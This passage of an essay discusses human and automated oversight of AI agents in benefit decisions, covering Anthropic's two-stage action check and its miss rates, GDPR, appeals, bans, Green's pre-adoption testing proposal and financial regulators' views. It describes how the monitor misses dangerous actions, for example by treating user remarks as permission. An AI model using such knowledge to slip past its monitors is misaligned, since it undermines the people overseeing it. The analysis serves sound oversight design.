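The check covers actions that could do real damage, such as running commands outside the project. A fast filter first allows or blocks each action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reconsiders the same evidence more carefully. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

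| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous real actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, but the sample of dangerous actions had only 52. With a sample that small, a measured miss rate of 17 percent could easily mean a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission for it. A check on the welfare agent could make a similar mistake by treating an unanswered letter as grounds to stop payments.

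The check sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. When the developers included the explanations and the results of the agent's searches, the check did worse at catching dangerous actions. This design would also suit the welfare agency, where a check could read the claimant's records and the agent's log but not the memo. But it would still approve the averaged wages if nobody had fetched the payroll.

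Every agency would also have to choose between more misses and more interruptions. Anthropic used both stages, accepting more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. An agency with caseworkers available could use only the first stage, which flags more readily, and have them sort out the false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fast filter's rates applied to 10,000 welfare memos, 500 of them wrong. It would flag about 467 wrong memos and 808 correct ones. The ten caseworkers would have 37 minutes for each flagged memo, compared with 4.7 minutes per memo if they reviewed them all. Errors would also be common among the memos they reviewed, since more than a third of those flagged would be wrong. If the caseworkers caught 80 percent of the flagged errors and wrongly rejected 1 percent of the flagged correct memos, the agency would make about 134 wrong decisions, compared with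 527 in the inattentive office, where caseworkers reviewed every memo.

That is a large improvement, but about 8,725 memos would take effect without anyone reading them, and 33 of them would be wrong. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, each unread memo is a solely automated decision, and the agency needs a law that authorises it. A claimant who loses her benefit can also insist on human intervention. Having a second program read her letter about the hospital doesn't satisfy that right, however accurate the program is.

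A program also can't be answerable in the way Crootof and colleagues describe. A tribunal can't ask it to justify itself under oath, and disciplining it would be meaningless. The agency would have to name an official who sets the threshold for flagging, sees the results of the rechecks and can switch the system off. That official could fairly be held responsible for the 33 errors as a group, but that is different from having considered any of those claimants' circumstances.

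Anthropic says users shouldn't simply substitute its check for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It recommends the check mainly to people who would otherwise skip permissions altogether.

### Limits, appeals and bans

Some errors are easier to prevent than to catch. The agency could bar the agent from recommending that payments stop unless the file contains monthly payroll data, the payment history and proof that the claimant received the letter. In the summer job case, the agent would have had to find the payroll data or pass the case to a person. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without relying on anyone's attention. However, staff would have more unfinished cases to handle, and the rule would cover only the evidence that somebody thought to list.

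A stricter limit would let the agent recommend decisions in the claimant's favour but never against her. A caseworker deciding whether to stop a benefit would then have no recommendation to defer to, but might still accept the agent's account of the facts. The agency would save less money, since it bought the agent to find overpayments.

Appeals catch different errors, because claimants know things that aren't in any record. But few people appeal. Cigna expected 5 percent of people to appeal its PxDx denials. If the same share of wrongly refused claimants appealed, and all of them won, appeals would catch only 5 percent of wrongful refusals, a lower rate than that of the software testers. People who are in hospital or don't have a lawyer may also be less likely to appeal.

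Appeals protect claimants much better when they are heard before a decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The claimant can then keep paying her rent while she disputes how her summer job was counted, though the state will also continue some benefits to people who turn out not to qualify. An appeal also needs an official who investigates without the agent's summary, because an official who relies on it may accept the same averaged wages. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should search for other claimants affected by the same error, which would help at least some of those who never complained.

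Banning a tool makes sense where it would be unjust even if it worked, or where nobody can repair its mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime, so whether the ban applies depends partly on that assessment.

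Bans have a downside, because people make terrible decisions without AI too. A general ban on risk scores, for example, would have ruled out the tool that reduced children's hospital admissions in Grimon and Mills's trial. An agency that doubts its AI agent could ban it from the decisions where mistakes do the most damage, such as ending disability benefits, and still let it search records.

### Green's proposal to test oversight before adoption

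All these remedies let an agency adopt an AI agent first and find out later whether its reviewers can cope. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green instead proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all before anyone uses it on the public.

The agency would first write a report showing that an algorithm suits the decision. Even an accurate tool may be a poor fit for a decision that depends on individual circumstances. The report must also give evidence that the planned human oversight works. If no suitable evidence exists, the agency must produce it, for example by testing how the intended reviewers behave with the tool. The agency then publishes the report, and the public or its representatives decide whether to approve the plan. If the evidence is poor, the agency must change or abandon the plan.

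The welfare agency might test its caseworkers on closed cases with known outcomes, including those of seasonal workers and claimants who never received their letters. The caseworkers would review the agent's memos under the conditions they will face on the job, with 4.7 minutes per memo if that is what the budget allows. If they caught 15 percent of the errors, the agency couldn't promise that a caseworker protects every claimant. It might then hire more people, restrict the agent or stop using it.

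This proposal puts the burden on the organisation that chooses the tool, which is its main advantage over telling reviewers to be more careful. One objection is that it would cause delays. A small agency may not have anyone who can run such a test, and the provider could replace the model a month after approval. Repeating the whole test for each update would be very expensive, though a standing set of test cases would reduce the cost. Good behaviour in a test may also fade over a year of routine, so the rechecks would still be needed.

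The test should also include caseworkers' unaided decisions for comparison, because caseworkers made mistakes before the agent arrived and the old system was never required to provide evidence that it worked. The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills shows that this kind of evidence can be collected. The welfare agency could likewise use its agent on some randomly chosen cases and learn from the results before extending it to everyone.

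Green's proposal for public approval is harder to defend as a guarantee, because voters may be happy with a system that is hard on benefit claimants. But publication would at least give claimants' lawyers a written claim about how well the review works, which they rarely have now and could compare with the results.

### Financial regulators and the case for keeping review

Some of the plainest official doubts about human review come from finance. In February, members of an advisory group noted that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered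 overall accountability more important.

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. For financial markets, Breeden suggested exploring automatic limits or kill switches that could halt trading if faulty models caused a crash.

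An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, and people can't monitor every step in real time as firms use more agents. For this reason, the FSB suggested in draft guidance published in June that monitoring might need another AI. It also said a firm's board could prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

This argument is strong against asking a person to approve every step, but much weaker against having a person decide whether to stop someone's benefit. Breeden was talking about agents that trade securities or restock a fridge, where pausing for approval can defeat the purpose. The welfare agent may also take hundreds of steps, but they lead to one recommendation about one claimant, who would much rather wait another day than lose her income by mistake.

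The FSB moved towards more human oversight after consulting on the draft. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the final guidance of 15 October calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

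Making an official accountable for the whole process can't replace review of individual cases, because that official won't know that one claimant was in hospital. An agency that does this should stop pretending that caseworkers control the system, but it should keep them reviewing cases because they are the only people who might phone the claimant.

There is also a practical case for keeping the requirement despite its disappointing results so far. Many of the worst results come from people who had little time, little information or no stake in the outcome. An agency that no longer needed reviewers would have little reason to improve those conditions, and it would soon lose the staff who know how to calculate an overpayment. The false fraud findings in Michigan show how much harm unreviewed decisions can cause.

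Green's objection still applies, since a review requirement may reassure the public without protecting anyone if reviewers only sign off on the agent's recommendations. An agency that cites its caseworkers' review to justify using an agent should therefore have to publish their catch rate, their false override rate and how it measured both. If it can't show that they improve on the agent alone, it should either pay for better review or stop citing review as a safeguard against the agent's errors. Even then, it should still give claimants the human reviewer the law promises them.
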